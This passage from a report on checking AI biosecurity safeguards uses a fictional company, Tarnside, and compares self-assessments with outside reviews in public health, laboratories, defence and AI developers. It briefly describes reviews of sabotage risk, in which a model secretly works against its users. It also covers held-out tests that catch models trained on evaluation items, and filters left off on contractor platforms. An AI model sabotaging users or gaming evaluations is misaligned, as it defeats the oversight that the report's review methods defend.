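Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, and argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. The wider safety case also requires that the red team be at least as capable and well equipped as the novices, that the requests represent what attackers would want, and that the model behave in the test as it does for customers.

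The argument suits Tarnside's agent when it answers questions about laboratory work, but it fits the rest of the system poorly. It concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, while many of Tarnside's customers are professional biologists. The fourth assumption is doubtful for a protein-design tool, which might make an attempt more likely to succeed, not just faster. The sixth is harder to defend for an agent that works through the night. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works poorly for harms that take only a few requests or happen within days.

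A release decision also has to remain justified after release. The example developer tests before deployment, keeps a red team working afterwards, and corrects any problem within a month, before the estimated risk exceeds the threshold T. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly failed completely, the risk took three months to reach T, so a month was fast enough. Both periods depend on invented values, so Tarnside should find out how quickly it can actually switch the agent off, preferably by practising.

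The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible path. Tarnside might reasonably use its safety case to bring the agent back as an adviser, but it can't use the case to let the agent order proteins, because the case includes no evidence about the laboratory.

### Gaps with no agreed repair

Some rows in a gap register will have an empty guidance column. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them across models. It also finds that evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model itself and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Tarnside had to invent its own tests for permissions and logs, and another company's tests might be easier or harder. The paper proposes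 "safeguard levels" that would combine the different results, but the proposal is still preliminary.

Developers of biological tools have even less guidance. NTI says that no best practices exist for assigning risk levels to these tools, and that developers lack standard licences for sharing them. Tarnside's level 3 is therefore its own opinion, and another careful developer could choose level 2 and drop the identity check for API users. Nobody has agreed what a filter for the protein model's designs should block. Tarnside can compare designs with known dangerous sequences, but this is little help in assessing a protein that resembles none of them.

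Guidance is also sparse for AI tools connected to laboratories. NTI warns that tools connected to laboratory robots may need additional oversight, but doesn't specify what kind. The Frontier Model Forum mentions licences, audits and regulation for automated laboratories, but notes that regulation often lags behind the technology. Neither specifies which firm should examine a design when two are involved. Tarnside devised a sensible repair, with a biologist and an approval code, but no standard supports it.

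The register should distinguish gaps that nobody has repaired yet from gaps that nobody knows how to repair. For the second kind, Tarnside records where it looked for guidance, what it restricts in the meantime, who accepted the remaining risk, and when it will look again. Without the record of the search, busy engineers would soon overuse the answer "no agreed repair". If no restriction makes the remaining risk acceptable, the company has to do without the feature. For now, Tarnside's agent may draft an order, but a person has to send it.

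## How self-assessed answers compare with outside checks

The imaginary company Tarnside's score fell from 85% to 48% when a colleague looked for evidence behind the answers. This example shows how a score can fall, but not how often that happens. Measuring how often requires people inside and outside an organisation to score the same controls at about the same time. The largest set of such paired scores comes from public health, where governments rate their own defences against disease and visiting experts then rate the same defences.

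### Countries' scores and their visitors' scores

Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement between 196 countries, each government reports every year on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, now using a form called SPAR (States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting). After the West African Ebola epidemic, several review panels concluded that self-reports were not necessarily accurate, and in 2016 WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). A country volunteers for a JEE, ideally every four to five years, and a team of about 8 to 12 international experts spends a week assessing it.

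*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,445 pairs of scores from 108 cases, across 93 countries, in which a government completed both assessments in the same calendar year. Each pair matches indicators that measure the same thing. The current forms place each indicator at one of five levels, each worth 20 points out of 100. On average, the self-scores were 13.2 points higher than the outside scores (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 16.0), as if governments had rated themselves one level too high on two of every three indicators.

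The gap has narrowed considerably since the first evaluations:

| Period | Paired assessments | Average excess of self-scores |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | 52 | 20 points |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | 31 | 8 points |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | 3 | Somewhat larger, but from too few cases to interpret |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | 22 | 6 points |

Earlier studies also found that outside scores were lower than self-scores. In Tsai and Katz's *Measuring Global Health Security*, outside scores for 32 countries were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower than self-scores from the same year, equivalent to 20 to 30 points on a 100-point scale. *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour, 2019) reported a self-assessed average of 75% and an outside average of 56% for 2017. For 2018, after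 WHO had redesigned the self-assessment, the averages were 53.2% and 52.6%. Bishowkarma and colleagues found a gap of 8 points once they added the next two years.

In the latest period, 25 of 28 indicators showed no statistically significant difference between self-assessed answers and outside checks, but with only 22 assessments, a moderate difference can easily fail to reach significance. The researchers also work for WHO, which designed both forms.

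Self-scores and outside scores agreed best for countries with very low or very high capacity. Bishowkarma and colleagues think the agreement at the low end confirms that those countries have real gaps. Some of the agreement comes from the limits of the scale, as they partly acknowledge. On a scale from 20 to 100, two scores that average 90 can differ by at most 20 points, while two that average 60 can differ by 80. Still, a government has little obvious reason to invent weaknesses, so a self-reported "no" is probably more reliable than a "yes".

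#### What is missing on biosecurity

None of these studies gives a separate gap for biosafety and biosecurity. The first self-assessment form had no section on them, whereas the JEE has two indicators, one for a national system and one for training and practice. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity* (Guyo, Berta and colleagues, 2022) reports that South Sudan scored 1 out of 5 on both in 2017, and that most countries in WHO's African region also lacked capacity in this area. Applying the 13-point average to biosecurity, which is often less developed than, say, vaccination, would be a guess.

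#### How independent the visitors are

The JEE is also less independent than its name suggests. According to *Joint External Evaluation*, an account of the process, the country first rates itself on the JEE's form, and the visiting evaluators read the result before they arrive. In South Sudan, the evaluators and the national experts then agreed on each score. People who start from somebody else's number tend to stay near it, so a team that had never seen the self-assessment might have given lower scores. The measured gap between self-assessed and external scores may therefore be too small.

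In pilots of the *PHC Progression Model*, a tool for assessing primary health care, insiders and outsiders in five countries scored the same measures and then agreed on a final score. On average, all three scores matched for 60% of measures, and the insiders' score was two or more levels away from the final one for only 7%. In *Improving institutional research ethics capacity assessments*, staff at three African institutions rated themselves higher than visitors did in most domains. The researchers treat neither set of ratings as correct and use the differences to start conversations.

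### Laboratories

Laboratory audits ought to provide a closer comparison, but a search found no study that compares laboratories' self-scores with their official scores under SLIPTA, a WHO scheme for improving African laboratories. Both sets of scores should exist, because the scheme uses a checklist that awards up to five stars for quality management, and a laboratory must score itself at 55% or higher before it can enroll.

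The closest evidence comes from Uganda, where the health ministry picked 16 laboratories that had done well in its monitoring audits and wanted to fast-track them all to international accreditation. Auditors from the African Society for Laboratory Medicine visited in November 2016 and thought six could apply immediately, according to CPHL's *Report of the Quality Audit of 16 Ugandan Laboratories* (2024). Of the other ten, three earned one star and one earned none.

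Officials seem to have overrated their own laboratories, but the difference may be partly statistical. When laboratories are picked for scoring best in one round of audits, some will have happened to do well that day, and these will tend to score lower in the next round even if both sets of auditors are equally strict. The report does not include the earlier scores, which would help to settle the matter. The outside teams included 24 Ugandan trainees, several of whom worked at hospitals under audit.

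*Progressing beyond SLMTA*, a study of Kenyan laboratories, left the first round of scores out of its analysis because the auditors were not certified. For the later rounds, it used certified auditors who had never worked with the laboratory they were auditing.

### Defence contractors

American defence contractors have to score themselves on NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements for protecting sensitive government information. Scores range from −203 to 110. According to the *NIST Requirement Notice*, a guide for award recipients, every new award requires a score, and a self-assessed score no more than three years old is enough.

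The government can then check contractors' self-assessments, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires contractors to give government assessors access to their facilities, systems and staff when a higher-level assessment is necessary. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment*, a software vendor's guide, explains that the defence department assigns low confidence to self-assessments, medium confidence to government reviews and high confidence to reviews in which assessors also see the controls working. SPRS's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)*, a page about the government database that holds the scores, lists this confidence level beside the date, the scope and the version of the security plan. Tarnside should do the same, because readers who see only "85%" can't tell that the company gave itself that score.

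SaltyCloud also claims that self-reported and audited scores can differ significantly. The claim is plausible, but the company sells compliance software, and a search found no published paired scores to support it. Not all the anecdotes suggest inflated scores. One consultant told Pivot Point Security (2022) that most of his defence clients were entering scores between −50 and 50, which suggests that many were willing to admit serious gaps.

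### AI developers

A search found no study in which an AI developer and an outsider scored the same controls. Outsiders have scored developers' safety frameworks and have applied STREAM to their reports, but the developers didn't fill in the same rubrics. OpenAI's and SecureBio's refusal rates for GPT-5.6 Sol aren't directly comparable because the two organisations used different prompts. Outsiders may also lack the access needed for a fair comparison. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that independent testers mostly saw models with safeguards already in place, so outsiders couldn't check what developers reported about models without safeguards.

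*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, nevertheless calls developers' self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". It attributes this to commercial incentives, evaluators' familiarity with their own system, and tests that stop at release. The last problem would apply equally to an outsider who tests a model only once, before release. On the other two, the health data support a milder conclusion, since self-scores were too high but moved much closer to outside scores over time. Brundage and colleagues claim more cautiously that outsiders can guard against groupthink, and they cite evidence that third parties have found problems that developers then fixed.

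The gap between self-assessed answers and outside checks probably runs in the same direction for AI, because it does so among governments, hospitals and universities with quite different work, but its size doesn't carry over. AI companies have no agreed definitions and little experience of outside checks, so they resemble governments in 2016 more than in 2023, which suggests a large gap. However, outsiders can test some AI controls directly, which they can't do with a ministry's response to an epidemic. For example, an assessor can try to open a forbidden connection in a minute.

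Disagreement between a company and an outside assessor also doesn't prove that the company is wrong. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outside assessors gave one developer 21%, while another outside group had given it 5%. A 16-point gap between a company's own score and an outsider's may therefore be no larger than the gap between two outsiders.

### Why the scores differ

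An owner can give a higher score than an outsider for at least four reasons, and they call for different remedies. The examples below come from Tarnside.

| Cause | Example | Sign that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of one's own system | Nobody has asked about the cloud host's backups of the weights | The owner is surprised and accepts the lower score |
| Generous reading of the question | A scientist counts a control that exists only in the test version of the agent | Both sides agree on the facts but not on the score |
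| Change since the answer | The supplier replaced the language model three months after the capability test | Old records support the old answer |
| Incentive | Somebody marks two weak laboratory questions "not applicable" to clear the floor | The same person answers differently when nothing depends on the score |

Real change between the two assessments is the easiest cause to rule out as the main explanation for the gap in countries' scores. Assessments from the same calendar year can be months apart, but change in that time would raise some outside scores and lower others, so it can't easily explain why self-scores were higher for 25 of the 29 indicators over the whole period. Change is harder to rule out for a single laboratory. *From grass to grace* describes a hospital laboratory in Cameroon where 11 months passed between the last local audit and the official one, which is long enough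 for real improvement or decline. At an AI company, even a month between assessments may be too long to rule out change.

The best-supported explanation for the gap between self-assessed and external scores is that countries read the questions generously. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that self-assessors may be satisfied that a capacity exists, while visiting evaluators want to see it function. The gap shrank after WHO replaced a 256-question questionnaire with one that asks countries to choose a single described level for each indicator. But by 2018 many governments had also been through a Joint External Evaluation or watched a neighbour go through one, and the countries in each period were not the same. The studies can't separate the effect of the better wording from the effect of this experience.

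Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, reasoned that governments under public scrutiny would find it harder to exaggerate, so countries with strong civil liberties should have smaller gaps between their self-assessed and external scores. In the 74 countries with external scores, the association with civil liberties was too uncertain to interpret (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.30 to 1.57). More developed countries, however, had about three times the odds of an above-average gap.

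The study concludes that differing interpretation is the main cause of the gaps between self-assessed and outside scores, because rich countries have many experts with their own ideas about what a question means. That may be right, but nobody asked the experts how they interpreted the questions. Very poor countries may have small gaps simply because both scores are near the bottom. The study also doesn't rule out exaggeration, since some countries with few civil liberties and weak health systems kept giving themselves 100% on more than 80% of the items.

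The evidence that self-assessments are wrong because of ignorance, rather than deliberate exaggeration, is mostly anecdotal. *One laboratory's progress toward accreditation in Tanzania* reports that staff at the Amana Laboratory were surprised and disappointed when auditors gave it 36% at its first audit. Staff who had deliberately exaggerated would presumably have been less surprised. In the 2026 cybersecurity tests, Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that a test environment was offline, which suggests that ignorance also matters at AI companies.

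By adding a step to its own outside checks, a company can learn more about why self-assessed and outside scores differ than it could from any of these studies. When they differ, the assessor shows the owner the evidence and asks for a new answer, and both write down why they think the first answers differed. This won't catch an owner who is determined to lie, but it will show whether the question was badly worded or the owner didn't know about the backups.

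### When the answer is worth money

Whether respondents have a motive to exaggerate depends on what a high score brings them. A ministry that hopes for foreign aid may gain more from admitting weakness, and Guyo and colleagues write that South Sudan's report went to outside partners partly to attract support. A company that needs a contract has reason to overstate its score. SSE's *Complete Guide for SPRS*, also written by a vendor, reports that large contractors increasingly set minimum scores for their subcontractors.

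Laboratories just below a fixed pass mark are the most tempted to inflate their scores. A laboratory that honestly scores itself at 30% is unlikely to claim 55%, but one at 53% needs only a generous reading of two or three questions. Anyone who collects many self-scores can check for this by looking for a suspicious number just above the mark. Funders and AI providers could make it easier to be honest by accepting low scores with a credible plan to improve them. DARPA (2025), the American defence research agency, tells its applicants in capital letters that they do not need a perfect score.

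Penalties are the other approach. SSE warns that an inflated score can expose a contractor to the False Claims Act, under which the US government can recover money from those who defraud it. OpenAI's warranties also attach consequences to false answers. How much such threats help depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose a false answer brings a gain *G* if nobody discovers it and a loss *L* if somebody does. With a probability of discovery *p*, a purely self-interested company profits from lying if

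(1 − *p*) · *G* > *p* · *L*

If assessors check one contractor in 50 and always detect a lie, the loss from being caught must be at least 49 times the gain before lying is no longer worthwhile. Checking one in five reduces that to four times. A modest number of real checks can therefore deter lying more than a severe penalty clause in a contract. Most people are more honest than this calculation assumes, but it shows why a warranty is weak protection without checks.

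Penalties don't prevent wrong answers that respondents sincerely believe, and they might discourage companies from looking for problems. It is unknown whether the False Claims Act has made contractors' self-scores more accurate, because finding out would require paired scores from before and after enforcement. It seems sensible to reserve severe penalties for knowing or reckless falsehoods and to let companies correct honest mistakes without losing access.

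### What self-assessment does better

Self-assessment reaches far more countries than outside evaluation. In 2021, 184 countries completed the annual self-report, while only three had both a Joint External Evaluation (JEE) and a self-report to compare between January 2021 and June 2022, when the pandemic restricted visits. Even in normal years, a country that relied on JEEs alone would wait four or five years for new results. Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, therefore examined whether the annual reports could monitor progress between visits. The case for frequent self-assessment is stronger for AI systems, which can change every month.

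Insiders also know about things that visitors miss. The team in South Sudan visited one airport and one border crossing, and relied on documents and discussion for the rest of the country. At Tarnside, an outside assessor would probably not think to ask about a second laboratory that takes overflow orders, but the people who pay its invoices know about it.

Self-assessment plausibly makes staff more aware, but this effect is poorly measured. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes a workshop of two to three days that Sierra Leone holds each year, where officials from human health, animal health, the environment and national security discuss the evidence for every score and present it to the whole group. They very likely learn something from one another, but this description doesn't measure the workshop's effect.

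Most studies that report figures combine assessment with other help. In *Strengthening Biorisk Management Capacities in Burkina Faso*, ten laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens raised their average biosafety and biosecurity score from 25% to 45% in a year. This is the most relevant result for biosecurity, but outside organisations took part in the assessment and the laboratories also received a programme of improvements, so the increase can't be attributed to self-assessment. *The performance of select universities of medical sciences* reports that the total gap between internal and external scores at six schools fell from 1,920 to 1,240 points between two rounds. The schools may have learned through repetition what the external assessors wanted, but there was no comparison group.

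Outside scores have not proved better than self-reports at predicting what happens in a crisis. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of the years 2010 to 2016, when self-reports were almost the only scores available. It found that a 10% higher score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer disease events spreading across borders. This doesn't prove that the capacities prevented the events, but it suggests that the self-reports contained real information. Studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, found no clear association between countries' outcomes and either kind of score.

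A company can correct its self-assessed total at less expense than a full outside check by having an outsider score a sample of its answers. Tarnside could answer all 24 questions every quarter and have an outsider score eight of them, chosen at random after the answers are final. If the outsider's scores were 0.5 points lower per question on average, Tarnside would subtract 24 × 0.5 = 12 points from its own total, lowering it from 41 to 29 out of 48. With only eight answers checked, the corrected total could be off by ten points or more, but it would become more accurate as the checks accumulated. The correction doesn't show which of the other 16 answers are wrong, so the questions about the laboratory need an outside check every time.

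## Putting the self-assessment in front of external reviewers

Suppose Tarnside has finished the five repairs in its gap register, answered its 24 questions again, and now wants outside reviewers to check the answers. How much they can confirm depends mostly on what Tarnside lets them see, and even a famous reviewer can't confirm much from the company's website. Tarnside should therefore decide what access to give reviewers before it chooses them.

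### What each level of review can confirm

| Level of review | Answers it can confirm at Tarnside | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public documents | The company has a policy, and the policy contains the commitments that the answers mention | Staff may not follow the policy |
| Reading unredacted documents | The capability test covered the current version, and the company set its stop score before the test | The documents leave out whatever their writers didn't know |
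| Interviewing staff | Each control has an owner who can explain how it works and when it last failed | The owner may be sincerely mistaken |
| Testing the system | The agent keeps to a customer's limits, and the filter refuses what it should | The next update may change the result |
| Continuing presence inside the company | Staff record overrides, repeat tests after updates and act on bad results | The evaluators may see only some teams, or start to think like colleagues |

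Reviewers with more access to a system still need documents and interviews. An assessor with a test account can check that a filter works today, but would need the override log to find out that an engineer turned it off for a week in March. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, observe that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how an organisation builds and runs a system and what the system produces. Documents and interviews are better for checking the process, and tests are better for checking the results. Tarnside's questionnaire covers both, so a reviewer who only tests the agent would leave much of it unchecked.

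The Frontier Model Forum (2025) instead distinguishes assessments of a model's dangerous capabilities, which its members do first, from assessments of their mitigations. It thinks outsiders can help with both. Tarnside needs outsiders for both because its agent failed the capability test and now depends on a second filter. If the reviewers looked only at capability, they would confirm that the agent is dangerous but not learn whether the filter works. The Forum recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which gives developers much discretion over whether to use them.

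### Scoring what companies publish

External reviewers can assess public documents without permission. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. These policies describe how developers will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The 12 developers are those that kept a promise, made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, to publish a framework.

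The researchers derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. One researcher gave the initial scores in three areas and another in the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. For each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion, the team published a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

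Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer copying the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, so most developers could improve a great deal without devising new provisions.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
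| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Developers have the most room to copy one another on governance. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer. But nobody has published a good method for analysing the risks, so a developer that wants one will have to devise its own.

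The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, as the researchers acknowledge. Some are also out of date, such as Anthropic's, which is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and readers can check the quoted passages for favouritism.

#### What documents alone leave out

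A score based on a developer's documents can be too low if the developer has strong safeguards but says little about them, or too high if it makes detailed promises and breaks them. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. They conclude that outsiders can't tell the two kinds of developer apart without independent audits.

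The criteria also measure whether a commitment exists rather than whether it is any good. A developer gets credit for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, and for promising an outside audit even if it then picks auditors who know nothing about the subject. Before its repairs, Tarnside would have scored well if it had published an admirable policy on human approval of laboratory orders, even though the agent's forgotten account still worked.

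The scoring is still useful for checking wording. Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" because nobody can check whether a developer has kept a promise worded that way. Tarnside can look for the same phrases in its own answers before the reviewers arrive.

They also found that almost no developer commits to looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, a weakness that questionnaires share.

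### Reading the unredacted documents

A reviewer who reads the full text of a report can say whether its conclusion holds without repeating the hazardous details.

In 2026, SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company rated the dangers of its own models, including Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio called its external review "the first of its kind", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The review describes a process in which an assessor receives all the non-public data behind a risk rating, gets answers to follow-up questions, and then publishes its own conclusions. In the report, Anthropic assesses the production of novel weapons as a separate threat, with its own sections on capabilities, mitigations and overall risk. A reviewer can therefore accept one rating and dispute another, so Tarnside should ask for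 a verdict on each question rather than on the whole form.

Anthropic has not announced a similar review for every model since. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave outsiders an early version to assess for certain risks, but it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel weapon.

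Anthropic's conclusion about that model depended heavily on a small number of experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one RNA design test, human participants had up to two or three hours, while the model had two hours and a limit of one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A reader of the public evidence can suspect that a larger allowance would have raised the model's score, but only someone with access to the model and the test can check.

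#### How METR reviews Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published more about how such reviews work. Its reviews of Anthropic cover automated research and the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the people who use it. They don't cover biology, but Tarnside's reviewers could follow the same procedure.

For a pilot report in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The documents included the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's own internal review. METR tried to indicate wherever non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, which lets readers see what they are taking on trust. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again provided the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also judged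 the redactions against set criteria.

The most instructive disagreement concerns another section of the February 2026 Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it, which is a "gap" in the terms of Tarnside's questionnaire.

METR published two versions of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The original covers the report as METR first read it, and the updated version anticipates changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. An appendix lists the differences. The updated version still gives a negative verdict on the report's support for its claims. Companies often correct a document after a reviewer criticises it, and usually they should. Because METR published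 both versions, readers can see what its criticism changed.

Reviews do seem to lead to changes. Anthropic says it substantially revised its threat models after the 2025 pilot. It refers to two reviews, an external one from METR and one from an internal team, that endorsed its assessment of the risk but raised doubts about parts of the argument.

#### A gap that was open in February

Even an unredacted report contains only what its writers knew and chose to include. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 report.

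The filters were therefore off on these platforms in February, the month of the report that SecureBio reviewed. If a company doesn't know about such a gap, a reviewer won't find it by reading the company's account of its safeguards. Somebody could have found this one by logging in as a contractor and sending a harmless test request that the filters should block, or by comparing the list of platforms with the filters' logs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the numbers.

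### Testing the system

Testers see directly what a system does, but readers still need to know what was tested and who paid the testers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard for this, AEF-1. SecureBio, a member that helped write the standard, describes under five headings how it meets it.

| Heading in AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests versions close to the one that customers will get, asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and states which it received |
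| Conflicts of interest | Discloses whether the developer paid, and never accepts payment that depends on the result |
| Independence of the analysis | Chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and the text of its public reports |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes the tests, tools, settings and results, and the period during which it had access |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details, but gives developers no authority to redact unfavourable results |

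The request for an unfiltered version is important in biology because a test of the filtered model shows only what an ordinary customer can obtain today. A test of the unfiltered model shows what someone could obtain if the filters failed. Developers don't always agree to this request. SecureBio says in its report if it thinks its access was insufficient, so readers won't assume the model has no problems just because limited testing found none.

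SecureBio helped write the standard, and its description of its own compliance is a self-assessment. Under the payment rule, an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for early access to the next model and may hesitate to embarrass a company it hopes to work with again. Disclosing the funding lets readers take this conflict of interest into account but doesn't remove it. Tarnside could reduce the problem by signing a contract for several reviews in advance, so that the reviewer can't lose the second review by writing a harsh first report.

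Governments are also working on common rules. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance to third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Rules for security testing are less settled. The leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security, which suggests that current specifications are inadequate.

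#### Held-out test sets

SecureBio adds some practices that AEF-1 does not require. It keeps held-out sets of test tasks that it shows to nobody outside the organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. If a developer has trained its model on the other tasks, even by accident, the model will tend to score higher on those than on the held-out ones.

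Suppose Tarnside's second filter refuses 92% of the 249 most dangerous prompts in the test set that the company has used for months. An outsider then tries 50 new prompts of similar difficulty. If the filter refuses 84% of them, the difference could well be chance, because 50 prompts is a small sample. If it refuses only 70%, chance is an unlikely explanation, and Tarnside has probably tuned the filter to its own test set.

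SecureBio also puts canary strings in its tests, which are unique sequences of characters that help people find out whether a test has leaked onto the internet. It gives developers only summary statistics, so they can't see which tasks a model failed and fix only those failures. For tests that are private but not held out, it doesn't share the solutions or scoring information.

Keeping the outsider's prompts secret protects the measurement but makes the filter harder to fix. Tarnside's engineers need to read the harmless questions that the filter wrongly refused, and they can't identify those questions from the outsider's total. The company should use its own prompts to improve the filter and the outsider's hidden prompts to check whether the improvement is real.

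SecureBio publishes an independent report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, partly so that nobody can take its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its opinion. Tarnside should agree to both in the contract, before anyone knows the test results.

### Who can insist on a review

In most of these examples, the developer decided whether to involve external reviewers. Anthropic has since given some of this power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors. A change to Anthropic's safety policy in April 2026 lets the trust request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the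 trust had not requested a review of the August report.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment. Claude might well spot a weak argument, but a review by the company's own model is not external. The report also describes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons, so SecureBio's conclusions about the February report don't automatically apply to the August one.

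#### What the law requires

California's SB-53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

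The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Their providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Both the Californian law and the European code include biological weapons among the risks developers must consider.

Illinois's SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's auditor registry concern auditors more directly. Before relying on either, a company should have a lawyer check the current text and find out whether an audit must examine biological safeguards or only whether the developer followed its own framework. An auditor could confirm that a developer fully followed its framework without learning whether the framework would stop anyone from misusing a protein model.

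Tarnside is probably outside the Californian and European rules for frontier developers, because it rents its language model and its protein model is small and specialised. Its language model supplier may be covered, though, and Tarnside can ask for the supplier's framework and any outside reviews of it. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators. The company's proposal addresses biological attacks among other dangers, but it has no legal force.

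#### Evaluators inside the company

Having outside evaluators continuously present is the least tested level of review. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded external evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could notice a change of model or a disabled filter within days instead of at the next annual review.

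These commitments are voluntary, and their value for biosecurity will depend on the details. An embedded evaluator who specialises in cybersecurity may spend a year at the company and never examine the biological tests. Anyone who wants to rely on these evaluators should find out which teams they can visit, whether any of them is a biologist, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

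### Reconciling the findings with the answers

When a review ends, the company has two documents that don't match: its own questionnaire and the reviewers' report. The reviewers will have organised theirs around what they found, so somebody has to connect the two:

1. Freeze the answers before the review starts, with the date and the version of the system.
2. Write each of the reviewers' findings as a single sentence about a single control, and place it beside the question it concerns.
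3. Mark each answer as confirmed, contradicted or untested. Put any finding that matches no question in a separate list called "never asked".
4. For each contradicted answer, have the owner look at the evidence and explain the difference.
5. Correct the system, with an owner, a date and a closing test for each repair.
6. Correct the questionnaire, so that the same mistake would show up next time.
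7. Ask the reviewers to check the corrections.

Companies are likely to skip the sixth step because fixing the system feels like the end of the job. But a contradicted answer means the questionnaire failed too, since somebody answered the question, attached evidence and was still wrong.

An answer should count as confirmed only if the evidence supports it. If the reviewers believe an answer but find the evidence weak, as METR did with Anthropic's report, the answer counts as untested until the company produces stronger evidence.

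#### Four findings at Tarnside

Tarnside's reviewers spend two weeks with its unredacted documents, interview eight employees and use several test accounts. The table shows four of their findings.

| Finding | Tarnside's answer | Result | Change to the system | Change to the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest capability test covers the language model now in use, and the reviewers' own marking gives almost the same score | "We tested the current version. It scored 63%, above the limit of 60%, so we suspended the agent and added a filter" | Confirmed | None | Record who confirmed the answer, when and for which version |
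| A customer that moved to a smaller contract could still get designs outside its new limits for two days | "The agent passes on the customer's own permissions" | Contradicted | Look up the permissions at every call instead of storing a copy | Add "How soon does a change of contract take effect?" |
| The reviewers had no access to the laboratory's ordering system | "The laboratory rejects orders without a biologist's approval code" | Untested | None yet, and a person keeps sending the orders | Show that no outsider has checked this answer |
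| People paid to rate the agent's answers use a separate website, where the second filter doesn't run | None | Never asked | Run the filter there and review the past conversations | Add "Who can send the agent a message, and which filters apply to each group?" |

The confirmed answer is a good one, even though it reports a dangerous capability in the agent. Tarnside found the capability and acted on it, and the reviewers could follow every step. A company will misread its own results if it takes "confirmed" to mean "safe".

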